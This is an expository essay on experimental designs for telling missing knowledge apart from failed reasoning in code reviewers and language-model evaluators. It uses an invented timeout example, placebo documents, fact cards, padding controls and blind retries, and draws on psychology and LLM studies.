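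These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their verdicts. If they do, better recall of the correct definition helped cause the models to miss the error. The examples come from 78 false definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one of the four non-reasoning models rejected. Ejaz and colleagues chose these cases because reasoning models had failed on them, so they can't be used to estimate how often reasoning does harm. GPT-5.2 missed almost as many false definitions without reasoning (176) as with it (182).

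A model reviewing `fetch_order` could make the same kind of mistake. It might know that the library expects milliseconds and describe the code as converting the setting from seconds, because competent code would. It might then approve the code even though the conversion is missing.

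## How mixed effects can reverse the conclusion of an experiment

Extra time can help a reviewer recall forgotten facts, and reading reference material can use up time the reviewer needs for reasoning. If both happen in the same experiment, the experimenter may rank the causes of missed errors in the wrong order. The model below uses invented numbers to show how this could happen in the timeout review.

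### A hundred reviewers

Suppose 100 reviewers check `fetch_order` closed-book under a short time limit. Forty of them have the fact in hand, meaning that they can recall the timeout's unit in time. Given the fact, 70% of reviewers would complete the inference. If having the fact and completing the inference are independent,

P(detect) = P(fact in hand) × P(inference completed) = 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28.

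So 28 reviewers find the error and 72 miss it. Of those 72, 60 lack the fact and 12 have it but fail to complete the inference, which makes missing knowledge the bigger problem in this group.

The experimenter now tests three more groups. Extra time raises the share who complete the inference to 90%, but it also lets more reviewers remember the unit, so 60% have the fact. Documentation supplies the fact to 75% of those who lacked it, so 85% have it. But searching and reading leave less time for tracing, and only 50% complete the inference. With both aids, 60% remember the fact and the documentation supplies it to 75% of the rest, so 90% have it. The extra time makes up for most of the time spent searching and reading, and 85% complete the inference.

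| Condition | Fact in hand | Inference completed | Error detected | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 40% | 70% | 28% | – |
| Extra time | 60% | 90% | 54% | 26 |
| Documentation | 85% | 50% | 42.5% | 14.5 |
| Both aids | 90% | 85% | 76.5% | 48.5 |
| Better reasoning alone | 40% | 90% | 36% | 8 |
| Better knowledge alone | 85% | 70% | 59.5% | 31.5 |

The experimenter can run only the first four conditions and sees only their detection rates. Extra time raised detection by 26 points and documentation raised it by 14.5, so she concludes that reviewers mainly needed longer to reason. The last two rows show that if she could improve knowledge or reasoning alone, better knowledge would raise detection about four times as much as better reasoning.

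Of the 26 points gained from extra time, only 8 come from better tracing by reviewers who already had the fact. Another 14 come from reviewers who just needed more time to recall the fact, and 4 from reviewers who needed both better recall and better tracing. Documentation adds 31.5 points by supplying facts but takes away 17 because fewer reviewers finish the trace.

In this example, the ranking reverses only when both side effects are present. If extra time had not helped anyone remember the unit, it would have raised detection only to 36%, below the 42.5% with documentation. If documentation had not reduced tracing, detection would have reached 59.5% with it, above the 54% with extra time.

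The earlier evidence makes the direction of both side effects plausible. Physicians with UpToDate took 39% longer per question, and hurried residents listed fewer alternative diagnoses. But nobody has measured how large these effects are for code reviewers, and whether documentation or extra time ranks higher depends on their size. Documentation would rank above extra time if at least about 64% of the reviewers who had documentation still completed the inference.

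### Crossing the two aids

An experimenter who suspects side effects might compare all four groups, as the UpToDate trial did, and look for an interaction. She would find that extra time adds 26 points without documentation and 34 with it. The larger gain with documentation is not necessarily a sign of search load.

But documentation would also increase the gain from extra time if documentation changed only knowledge and extra time changed only reasoning. The detection rates would then be 28% with neither aid, 59.5% with documentation, 36% with extra time and 76.5% with both. Extra time would add 8 points without documentation and 17 with it, because more reviewers would have the fact and could benefit from finishing the trace. The difference between the two gains is 9 points here and 8 in the confounded experiment, so it barely helps her tell which experiment she has run.

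The interaction also depends on how she measures an improvement.

| Measure of improvement from extra time | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in detection rate | 26 points | 34 points |
| Ratio of detection rates | 1.93 | 1.80 |
| Ratio of odds (detections per miss) | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The two aids reinforce each other when we compare detection rates by differences or odds, but each helps slightly less in the presence of the other when we compare the same rates by ratios.

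*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a drive of 100 kilometres. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Whether the two increases are equal therefore depends on whether you measure speed or journey time.

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) shows that the same difficulty affects experiments on memory. Loftus imagined an experiment in which the probability of a correct answer fell faster in one condition than in another. Researchers would normally conclude that people forgot faster in that condition. Loftus drew four curves that might relate the quality of the stored information to the probability of a correct answer. Under two of them, people did forget faster in that condition. Under a third, they forgot at the same rate in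 both conditions, and under the fourth, they forgot faster in the other condition.

Only crossover interactions, in which an aid helps in one condition and does harm or nothing in another, survive every such change of scale that keeps the results in the same order. For example, if documentation lowered detection under a short time limit and raised it under a long one, no such rescaling could remove the pattern. The invented data contain no crossover because both aids always help.

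In *Buy three but get only two*, Garcia Marques and colleagues (2014) give a quick way to recognise the problem. They argue that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two experiment (one for each factor and one for their interaction) is always uninterpretable. Here extra time adds 30 points on average and documentation adds 18.5, while the interaction is 8. If an aid helped in one condition and harmed in the other, its average effect would be smaller than the interaction, because its two effects would partly cancel.

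Wagenmakers and colleagues surveyed psychology students and faculty, checked statistics textbooks and reviewed published articles, and concluded that experimental psychologists were generally unaware of this warning. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, point out that it also applies to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a reviewer finds an error.

### Additive factors and selective influence

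If we know how the parts of a process combine, we have a reason to prefer one scale. Saul Sternberg built a method on this idea in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). Suppose a person first identifies a stimulus and then chooses a response, so that

reaction time = identification time + selection time.

If blurring the stimulus slows only identification and an awkward response rule slows only selection, then blurring adds the same number of milliseconds whether or not the rule is awkward. Sternberg uses the term selective influence for cases where each manipulation changes one part of the process and leaves the other unchanged. His additive-factor method uses response times to infer which stages the manipulations affect. If the effects of two manipulations add up, they probably act on different stages, but if they interact, they must share at least one stage.

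*Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) describes how Sanders and colleagues used the method to study sleep loss. Sixteen people saw digits drawn in dots and responded aloud as fast as they could. Sometimes extra dots degraded the digit, and sometimes people had to give the wrong name, such as "three" for a 2. A night without sleep slowed responses by 17 milliseconds when the digit was intact and 98 milliseconds when it was degraded, but it hardly changed the extra time needed to give the wrong name. Sternberg infers that sleep loss impairs identifying the digit but not selecting the response. He calls this surprising because others had thought that sleepiness affects all thinking.

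For accuracy, the natural rule is that effects multiply. Sternberg cites Schweickert's finding that manipulations had multiplicative effects on the proportion of correct responses in several data sets. Schweickert's explanation was that a response is correct only if every stage works, so the stages' probabilities of success multiply. The timeout model has the same form, so its effects should be compared as ratios. If extra time affected only reasoning and documentation affected only knowledge, extra time would multiply the detection rate by 1.29 (0.90 ÷ 0.70) with or without documentation.

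The observed ratios are 1.93 and 1.80, so selective influence fails, as expected when both aids change both probabilities. But if each reviewer checks one function, an experimenter would need more than 8,000 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of distinguishing the two ratios. With 200 per group, she would probably find no significant difference and might wrongly infer that each aid had changed only the probability it was meant to change.

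Even a huge sample might not reveal the aids' side effects. If 91% of reviewers with both aids completed the inference, instead of 85%, the two ratios would be practically equal despite those effects. Sternberg cautions that a successful prediction supports a theory less when plausible rival theories predict the same result.

Completion can't rise above 100%, so better reasoning alone could have multiplied detection by at most 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.70). A ratio of 1.93 must therefore include some gain in knowledge. However, the experimenter can use this argument only if she knows that 70% of reviewers would have completed the inference at the start, and she can't work that out from the detection rates.

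The method also requires that a manipulation change how well people carry out the existing steps without adding, removing or replacing any. Documentation breaks this rule regardless of the ratios, because it adds searching and reading. Extra time may break it too. In Sternberg's example, people recall a list of words, and many researchers think they first report what is still in short-term memory and then switch to a different kind of search. Given extra time, a reviewer who has finished reading the code might similarly start recalling old bugs.

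Multiplying the two averages is valid only if knowledge and reasoning are uncorrelated across reviewers. Suppose half of the reviewers have a 70% chance of having the fact and a 90% chance of completing the inference, while the other half have chances of 10% and 50%. The averages are still 40% and 70%, but the group detects the error 34% of the time, not the 28% that multiplying the averages gives. This correlation is likely in the timeout case, since knowing the unit prompts a reviewer to trace the value.

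An experimenter can avoid assuming a combination rule if she measures each part separately. Sternberg calls such measures pure, and calls measures such as a detection rate composite. His example is Roberts's study of rats that pressed a lever for food. When food became available after 40 seconds instead of 20, the rats' pressing peaked 20 seconds later, but the peak rate hardly changed. When food came on 80% of trials instead of 20%, the peak rate rose by 42 presses a minute, but the time of the peak shifted by only about a second. Each manipulation mainly changed one measure, which is good evidence that separate processes control the timing and the rate.

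Reviewers could similarly take a quiz on the unit and a separate test of tracing. An accurate quiz at the end of the review would show that extra time had raised knowledge from 40% to 60%. The experimenter would then know that she had not manipulated reasoning alone, without having to choose between differences and ratios. But the quiz might jog a reviewer's memory, and a tracing test that supplied the unit would tell the reviewer what to look for. The experimenter could instead change the manipulations, for example by having a comparison group search without finding anything useful or by teaching everyone the unit beforehand.

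### What a null result can show

Reviewers may have lacked the fact even if documentation doesn't change their detection rate. In the model, documentation raises the share of reviewers who have the fact from 40% to 85%. Detection stays at 28% if the share of those reviewers who complete the inference falls from 70% to about 33%. If that share falls to 30%, detection drops to 25.5%, and documentation appears slightly harmful even though more reviewers have the fact.

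In *Reflections on Some Strategies for Causal Inference in Psychiatry*, Woodward distinguishes a cause's total effect from its contribution along each path. When completion falls to 33%, the total effect of documentation is zero because the loss from searching cancels the gain from knowledge.

If reviewers used the extra time, a null result from it is more informative than one from reference material. Extra time lets reviewers recall facts that come to them slowly and trace further. Both should raise detection, so their effects cannot cancel each other, and a null result is evidence against both.

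Extra time without reference material doesn't help reviewers who never learned the unit or those who would never think to trace the value, so the experimenter still can't tell which problem remains.

Fatigue or second-guessing could also hide a gain. In the model, extra time would raise detection to 54%, so almost half of the reviewers who found the error would have to lose track of it or talk themselves out of it to bring the rate back to 28%, which seems unlikely. But a gain of four points, to 32%, would disappear if only one in eight did so, and an experimenter could easily overlook that.

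Many null results are also imprecise. With 100 reviewers per group and a detection rate near 28%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between groups is about 12 points either way. An experiment of that size would usually miss the 8-point gain from better reasoning alone. An 80% chance of detecting that gain would require about 530 reviewers per group.

Sternberg objects to concluding that a manipulation has no effect because the data failed to show one. He suggests equivalence tests, which drug researchers use to show that two drugs have nearly the same effect. The experimenter decides in advance what difference would be too small to matter and claims "no effect" only if the data rule out anything larger. If she chose five points, she would need about 1,400 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of passing the test, even if extra time truly had no effect. Few studies of evaluators are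 nearly that large.

### When the total effect is enough

A manager choosing between extending the time limit and adding the documentation to the review tool may not need to know why reviewers missed errors. Reviewers catch 54 errors in a hundred with extra time and 42.5 with documentation, so she should choose extra time if the costs are similar, even though most of the missed errors came from missing facts. She also doesn't need to worry about scales, because the difference in detection rate is the number of additional errors caught per hundred.

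This is a good reply if she will use the same aid with similar reviewers and code, and has counted false alarms and staff time as well as missed errors.

Suppose she instead adopts the documentation for a team of veterans, 90% of whom already have the unit in mind. If it again supplies 75% of the missing facts and again lowers completion from 70% to 50%, detection falls from 63% to 49%. Documentation that raised detection by 14.5 points in the experiment now lowers it by 14. Veterans might search less and so lose less, but she could not have determined this from the original total effect.

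Woodward discusses a similar failure in a hypothetical experiment on jury service. A court in Riverside, California, sends some people a postcard warning of penalties for ignoring a summons, and more of them turn up. The same warning has no effect in neighbouring Orange County, or in Riverside when the researchers leave the court's official seal off the card. The first experiment correctly measures the effect of the officially sealed postcard in Riverside but does not support the general claim that warnings increase turnout. Woodward describes the difficulty as not knowing which part of the treatment had the effect.

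The manager faces this difficulty when she considers an untried remedy. Renaming the parameter to `timeout_ms` would show every reviewer the unit with almost no searching. In the model, if everyone noticed the name and completion stayed at 70%, detection would rise to 70%, well above what extra time achieves and probably at lower cost. She should test the new name directly. But if she had concluded from the original experiment that her reviewers mainly needed more time to reason, she would have had little reason to consider renaming the parameter.

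## Controls that match the workload without supplying the knowledge

In the timeout model, documentation lets more reviewers learn the unit but leaves them less time to trace the value, and the detection rate shows only the combined result. An experimenter can separate the two effects by adding a matched-load control, a group that does the same searching and reading but cannot learn the unit from it.

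### Placebo documents

Suppose she prepares two versions of the library's documentation. They are equally long and cover the same functions, but the placebo version replaces the sentence about milliseconds with another true sentence that doesn't give the unit. Reviewers with the placebo version search and read like those with the full version, but they know the unit only if they remember it. A third group works closed-book.

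In the model, placebo documents leave the share of reviewers who have the fact at 40%. Like the full documentation, they lower the rate at which reviewers complete the inference to 50%.

| Group | Fact in hand | Inference completed | Error detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Placebo documents | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Full documentation | 85% | 50% | 42.5% |

The two groups with documents complete the inference equally often, so the ratio of their detection rates depends only on knowledge. That ratio is 42.5 ÷ 20, or 2.125, the same as 85 ÷ 40. The experimenter learns that the documentation roughly doubled the share of reviewers who had the fact, but she doesn't learn either share. She can also calculate from 20 ÷ 28 that searching and reading cut the completion rate by 29%.

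The two groups differ by 22.5 points, but reviewers would gain 31.5 points, from 28% to 59.5%, if they knew the unit without having to search for it. The difference between the groups is smaller because the search load stops many reviewers in both groups from finishing the trace, and a reviewer who doesn't finish can't use the fact. To recover the load-free rate, the experimenter has to multiply the closed-book rate by the ratio of the two groups' rates (28% × 2.125 = 59.5%).

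But ratios of small percentages are imprecise. With 200 reviewers per group, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.9 for the ratio and from about 40% to 88% for the load-free detection rate. She could be confident that the documentation had supplied missing facts, but not that reviewers would catch twice as many errors if the parameter were renamed.

The calculation again assumes that knowledge and reasoning are uncorrelated across reviewers. It also assumes that both versions of the documentation require the same time and attention from reviewers, which is hard to arrange.

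### When readers find nothing

A reviewer with the full documentation can stop searching once she finds the unit, but a reviewer with placebo documents never finds it and may keep looking. If the longer search lowers the share of the placebo group who complete the inference from 50% to 40%, the group detects the error 16% of the time. The ratio then rises to 2.66, and the experimenter predicts a load-free detection rate of 74% instead of 59.5%. If reviewers with placebo documents instead give up early and 60% of them complete the inference, the experimenter will underestimate how much reviewers learned from the full documentation.

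She can reduce this problem by yoking the groups. She pairs each reviewer who has placebo documents with one who has the full version, records how long the partner spends in the documentation, and closes the placebo documents after the same time. Both groups then have equal search time on average. But the partner stopped after finding the answer, while the other reviewer may be halfway through a page and still wondering about the unit when the documents close. Yoking also doesn't control for integration load, since a reviewer who hasn't found a fact has nothing to relate to the code.

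Even an unsuccessful search can affect confidence. In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) reversed the placebo design by having both groups read the same explanations but only one group search for them. The searchers rated their ability to explain things more highly. Matthew Fisher reports that in his own experiments, searching raised people's estimates of their knowledge even when the search returned nothing helpful. These studies measured self-ratings, and nobody in them was checking work for errors. But if searching makes reviewers more confident, some of the fall from 28% to 20% could come from reviewers approving the code too soon rather than from lost time.

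The placebo text can also change what a reviewer believes about the timeout's unit. A sentence about retrying after a timeout might remind her of the unit, and one about another library, whose timeouts are in seconds, might persuade her that this library also uses seconds.

*Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments* (Porter and Velez, 2021) found that political scientists and other survey researchers use placebos inconsistently. It recommends averaging over many placebo texts when researchers don't know which side effects a placebo has to match. The experimenter could write ten versions of the replacement sentence and give each to a tenth of the group. That would reduce the influence of any one badly chosen sentence, but it wouldn't shorten the searches, because readers of all ten versions fail to find the unit.

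### Fact cards and the cue problem

The experimenter could nearly eliminate the search load, rather than match it, by handing reviewers a card that reads "`client.get` measures timeouts in milliseconds". But a reviewer who receives a single fact will reasonably assume that it matters, so she learns where to look as well as the unit.

An experiment on code review suggests how strong such a cue can be. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, review 160 lines of Java that contained two security flaws. The code wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break. Some participants had no special instructions. The rest read that the researchers were interested in security issues, and some of this group also had to work through a checklist with items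 that pointed to both flaws.

| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 46% | 68% |

(The 68% comes from the paper's count of 28 out of 41 participants. It prints the percentage as 61%.)

The instruction to look for security issues came with a definition of a vulnerability but no information about MD5 or error logs. It still raised detection by about 40 points for both flaws, so many reviewers who would otherwise have missed them must have known enough to find them. The main analysis counts only the flaws found, so it can't rule out that reviewers also became readier to object to anything. A card about timeouts would narrow the search far more than the word "security" does. If detection rose by 40 points with the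 card, the experimenter could easily credit the fact on it with an improvement that came from the hint about where to look.

Mixing the needed fact with nine other true facts about the library would weaken the cue, but a careful reviewer would then check all ten against the code, which restores some of the integration load that the card was supposed to remove. Braz and colleagues had a similar concern about their longer checklist, which contained items irrelevant to the code, so they made a shorter one to see whether removing those items would help. Neither checklist made a significant difference beyond the instruction itself. With about 40 people per group, though, the 11-point gap between the checklists on MD5 could easily be chance.

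It may be better to give the control group the same cue without the fact. Their card could say "`client.get` applies its timeout to each attempt separately", which draws attention to the timeout but leaves out the unit. Suppose 85% of reviewers who know the unit complete the inference with either card. Everyone with the fact card knows the unit, so 85% of them detect the error. If 40% of those with the cue card know it, 34% of that group detect the error. Dividing 34 by 85 gives 0.40, the share who knew the unit without being told.

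The cue card would probably also help some reviewers remember the unit. The ratio would then measure how many can recall it when prompted, which is worth knowing because reviewers who need only a prompt don't need a training course.

### Padding for language models

Workload looks easier to control with language models than with people, because an experimenter can fix every word of the input and the model can't stop reading partway or search for an extra ten minutes. To match the length of a reference document, the experimenter can add the same number of tokens of irrelevant text, much as repeated filler can match the length of a model's reasoning. But the content of the padding determines whether it affects the model's performance.

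Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a longer input hurts performance even when the model can find everything it needs. They took short problems that models usually solved and inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of essays between the information and the question. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the information and the question word for word.

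Llama-3.1-8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. In another example, a model given 25,000 spaces of padding correctly wrote that x2 equals 100. Three lines later, it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not solve the problem.

These failures resemble those of a reviewer who has read "milliseconds" but does not connect it with the settings file. Du and colleagues reduced them by having the model recite the relevant information, in effect writing its own fact card, and then solve the problem from that recitation alone in a new, short prompt. On school-level maths problems padded to 26,250 tokens, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

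The essays might have harmed performance by distracting the models, so Du and colleagues also tried padding with spaces, and then masked the padding so the model could not attend to it. The masked tokens still counted towards position, so the information remained thousands of positions away from the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy on the multiple-choice problems fell from 62.8% to 41.7%, and they concluded that length alone harms performance.

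In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) argues that masking is not a fair control for length. In Liu's task, the input contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and the model has to supply the code. The sentence stays in the same place while the text around it changes. The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Text around the sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neutral text, 32,000 tokens | 96–99% |
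| The same text, masked | 48–54% |
| Competing statements about codes, 8,000–32,000 tokens | 11–21% |

Masking lowered scores by around 46 points, depending on the type of neutral text, although the same text barely lowered them when left unmasked. Liu attributes the drop to the long gap that masking leaves in the position numbering, which does not occur in training. Masking is therefore itself a fat-handed manipulation, because it adds this gap while removing the distraction.

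Competing statements do harm in a different way. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens it can see. If the needed sentence has a relevance score s* and the other tokens have scores s_j, its share is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j)).

Suppose the needed sentence scores 10 and each of 30,000 neutral tokens scores −2. The sentence gets about 84% of the attention. If the neutral tokens are replaced with one rival sentence that also scores 10, its share falls to 50%. In Liu's data, the measured share of attention explained 35–58% of the variation in how much performance suffered, while length explained 2–8%. These are correlations, since Liu did not manipulate attention directly.

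The competing condition is also confounded because some of its statements give a different code for the river. Inputs of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 such contradictions on average. Nothing in the described setup marks one code as the right one, so part of the drop in accuracy reflects a question with several possible answers. In shorter inputs, accuracy stayed at 97–100% when the added statements had the same format but did not contradict the needed sentence.

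Liu's results come from one artificial retrieval task and, apart from one replication, from models with at most 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They also leave open whether length harms reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly without padding. With about 4,000 tokens of padding, its accuracy was 57.5% for neutral text, 53.9% for masked text and 36.0% for spaces. Spaces lowered accuracy the most, although they seem to be the emptiest padding possible. Liu did not test visible neutral text beyond 4,000 tokens on these questions.

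Liu's objection also applies only to the masked condition. Accuracy fell too when Du and colleagues used essays, which were ordinary visible text. Checking code is more like their problems than like finding a river's secret code, so long reference documents may lower a model evaluator's accuracy. The effect also depends on the model. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.

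### When a model uses the placebo

A model may also use a placebo as if it were relevant. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) gave Qwen3-4B competition maths problems and four earlier attempts at each. When all four attempts were wrong, the model got 15.5% right, compared with 27.7% when it saw only the problem. To test whether the wrong attempts caused the drop, Farmanfarmaian replaced them with equally long solutions to other problems.

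These placebo solutions lowered accuracy by 16.4 points, and 104 of the model's 192 wrong answers matched an answer from one of the unrelated solutions. An experimenter who used them as a control for length would have overestimated how much length alone lowers accuracy. Accuracy was 4.5 points higher with attempts at the right problem than with the placebo, but that difference could be due to chance.

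The earlier attempts also led the model to write less. When all four attempts were wrong, it wrote an average of 1,737 tokens, compared with 8,310 when it started afresh, although the token limit was the same in both conditions. Equal limits on reasoning tokens therefore don't guarantee equal deliberation, and neither do equal time limits for people.

Irrelevant solutions are not always harmful. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, put two solved programming tasks in front of a new one and found no measurable effect on three small models. Models may be less likely to copy two finished programs than four numerical answers, but this is a guess, because the studies used different models and tasks.

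Placebo text can also show when a treatment does very little. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models acting as judges were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo. The differences were not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a gain of several points.

An experimenter who wants to know why a model evaluator does better or worse with documents therefore needs several controls. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design that pads some prompts with irrelevant material mixed into the task and others with neutral text of the same length, so that comparing them holds length constant. The experimenter could extend this design to the timeout review as follows.

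| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Unrelated prose and no added text | Length |
| Library pages that don't mention timeouts and unrelated prose | Plausibility |
| The same pages with other libraries' timeouts in seconds, and without them | Competition |
| Pages with the unit and the same pages without it | The needed fact |

All the added texts should be equally long. If the real documentation mentions other timeouts, both versions in the last comparison should include them, or the experimenter will confuse the benefit of the fact with the harm from the other timeouts. Unrelated prose is a useful control only for models, because a human reviewer will stop reading once they see that it is irrelevant.

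### Blind retries

Feedback that comes with a second attempt needs a similar control, because a second attempt can succeed without any help. One such control is a blind retry, which gives the model the original problem again without feedback or its first answer.

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of models look for faulty steps in another model's solutions to competition maths problems. The panel flagged 877 solutions, of which 57.6% had the right final answer. The model then tried these problems again and could see its old solution. It got 71.2% right when it was told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when it was also told what was wrong with each step and how serious the fault was.

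The last five points come from a well-matched comparison, since the model had a second attempt and the same step numbers in both conditions. The comparison still doesn't isolate an explanation's effect on reasoning, because some explanations stated the corrected value. The rise from 57.6% to 71.2% is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no blind-retry condition, so part of the gain may have come from trying again. The panel had also selected these solutions for their faults, so some were probably unlucky attempts at problems the model usually solves, and a fresh attempt would tend to do better.

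Verma's main experiment shows how much the missing condition can matter. When a small model's program failed its tests, the model got up to eight more attempts under one of several conditions.

| After a failed program | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 70.9% |
| Blind retry | 74.9% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 80.2% |
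| Failed program and the test results | 68.8% | 81.0% |

The test results seem to help the smaller model by 12.2 points when compared with no retry, but it scored 6.1 points lower with them than with blind retries. The bare notice did as well as the test results, so the information in the results made no measurable difference. Verma attributes the lower score to anchoring. Models wrote a nearly identical program in 33–68% of retries when they saw their failed one, but in only 2–14% of blind retries.

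For the larger model, the differences between the retry conditions were too small to be significant. The study is good evidence that the choice of comparison can turn an apparent gain into a loss, but it is a preprint about short programs and small models, so we can infer little from it about how much current frontier models gain from feedback.

When a blind retry is used for reviewing code instead of writing it, the experimenter should also take one final verdict from each condition and include correct functions in the test. Verma counted a task as solved if any attempt passed the tests, but a reviewer has no tests to show which of her verdicts is right. Suppose a model evaluator flags 28% of faulty functions and 20% of correct ones each time it looks, and that its verdicts are independent. If any flag counted, eight looks would catch 93% of the faulty functions but also wrongly flag 83%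 of the correct ones.

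## Teaching the needed knowledge before the test

An experimenter can teach reviewers a fact in advance, which removes the work of looking it up instead of matching that work. She gives them a short course on the library, including the timeout's unit, and quizzes them until they all answer correctly. They review the code closed-book, and then she quizzes them again. She counts a missed error only if the reviewer still knows the fact needed to see it.

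Developmental psychologists have used this design to study a similar question: why older children draw more inferences from stories than younger ones. Older children also know more about the world, so either knowledge or reasoning could explain the difference.

### Turtles with ice skates

In *The Effects of Knowledge Availability and Knowledge Accessibility on Coherence*, Barnes, Dennis and Haefele-Kalvaitis (1996) taught twenty facts about an invented world called Gan to 51 children aged 6 to 15. On Gan, for example, bears have blue fur and turtles have ice skates attached to their feet. The researchers read out the list and then, for each fact, had each child pick the correct picture out of four. They corrected mistakes and repeated the failed items until the child had got each one right once.

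The children then heard a story in ten short episodes and answered questions after each. In one episode, Dack and Tane keep slipping on an icy path, and Dack wishes he were a turtle. The wish makes sense only if the child remembers the turtles' skates, so understanding it requires a coherence inference. They also put on bear-fur coats. Inferring that the coats are blue is an elaborative inference, because the child can follow the story without it. At the end, the researchers tested the children's memory of all 20 facts and scored inferences only for the facts each child still recalled.

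| Age | Facts recalled at the end, out of 20 | Coherence inferences made | Elaborative inferences made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 18.7 | .33 | .11 |
| 8–9 | 18.0 | .50 | .29 |
| 10–11 | 19.3 | .67 | .36 |
| 12–13 | 19.0 | .66 | .41 |
| 14–15 | 19.4 | .81 | .66 |

Final memory did not differ significantly by age, yet the oldest children made about two and a half times as many coherence inferences as the youngest. Missing facts can't explain a gap of that size. Leaving out forgotten facts could have inflated the scores, since a child who uses a fact is probably more likely to remember it later. But the youngest group forgot only about 6 or 7% of the facts. Even if they had used none of these, their coherence score would have been .31 instead of .33.

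Barnes and colleagues also classified the failures. In an integration failure, the child remembered both Dack's wish and the turtles' skates but did not connect them. In a premise failure, the child remembered the skates but not all of what the story had said. On the coherence questions, integration failures averaged 1.78 among the youngest children and 0.91 among the oldest, while premise failures averaged 4.56 and 1.00. About four-fifths of the improvement with age came from fewer premise failures.

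A reviewer can fail in the same way if she knows the unit but has forgotten the 30 in the settings file. An experimenter who attributed every miss by a knowledgeable reviewer to faulty inference would overlook this. But the classification doesn't establish what caused the failure. Barnes and colleagues point out that people remember text poorly when they find it hard to understand, so a child may have forgotten Dack's wish because she never worked out the reason for it.

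The timeout error has more in common with the blue coats than with the turtles. Dack's wish is puzzling, which gives a child a reason to search her memory, but `fetch_order` reads perfectly well to someone who never thinks about units. It is therefore a little worrying that even the oldest children made only two-thirds of the elaborative inferences. (Some of them may have pictured blue coats without mentioning the colour, since the question only asked what Dack and Tane took out of their bags.)

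In *Comprehension Skill, Inference-Making Ability, and Their Relation to Knowledge*, Cain, Oakhill and colleagues (2001) later used the same procedure with young children whose reading comprehension varied. Comprehension skill was still strongly related to making inferences when all the children knew the facts, and good and poor comprehenders failed to make inferences for different reasons.

### Available facts that are slow to arrive

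The first experiment made the facts equally available but not necessarily equally accessible. Barnes and colleagues take accessibility to depend on both how quickly a person can retrieve a fact and in how many contexts she can retrieve it.

Their second experiment, with 96 children, measured how quickly children recalled the facts they had been taught. Before the story, each child answered questions such as "What are the turtles on Gan like?", and the researchers timed the pause before each answer. They called an answer fast if the pause was more than half a standard deviation shorter than the average for the child's age group, and slow if it was more than half a standard deviation longer. The odds that a child used a fact were 2.12 times as high for facts recalled quickly as for facts recalled slowly. If children used 40% of the slow facts, for example, they would have used about 59% of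 the fast ones.

The link with recall speed was statistically significant only in children under 10 for coherence inferences, and only between ages 10 and 13 for elaborative inferences. Barnes and colleagues suggest that older children keep searching their memory when a story doesn't make sense, which gives them time to recall even facts that come to mind slowly, but that they otherwise use a fact only if it comes to mind easily. If adults behave similarly, slow recall would especially harm reviews of code that looks fine.

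This is a correlation, because the researchers did not manipulate speed. They compared children of the same age, but a child who answers quickly may also be a better reader, and some facts may be easier both to recall and to use.

The second experiment also included direct questions, such as "Why did Dack wish he was a turtle?"

| Group and type of question | Coherence | Elaborative |
|---|---|---|
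| Ages 6–7, original questions | .37 | .17 |
| Ages 6–7, direct questions | .71 | .86 |
| Ages 14–15, original questions | .71 | .52 |
| Ages 14–15, direct questions | .93 | .98 |

The youngest children's answers to the direct questions don't establish that they could reason well enough and that the story had simply overloaded them, because the questions changed at least three things. They repeated what the story had said, which reduced the load on memory. They made it clear that there was something to infer. They also came one to three minutes after the final memory test, when the facts were fresh. A reviewer who is asked "Is 30 the right value for a timeout in this library?" gets similar help.

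The youngest children still scored lower than the oldest on direct questions. When Barnes and colleagues adjusted for these scores, the age difference on the original questions disappeared. They take this to mean that younger children have some basic difficulty making the inferences, even outside a story. This is the study's best evidence for a reasoning limit, but the older children may also have done better on the direct questions because they could recall the facts faster.

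### Teaching to a speed criterion

In the timeout model, a quiz that accepts correct answers no matter how long they take would not separate knowledge from reasoning. Suppose every reviewer passes the quiz, but 70% can recall the unit in time during a short review and 95% can during a long one. As before, extra time raises the share who complete the inference from 70% to 90%. Detection then rises from 49% (0.70 × 0.70) to 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90), a ratio of 1.74, while better reasoning alone would give a ratio of 1.29 (0.90 / 0.70).

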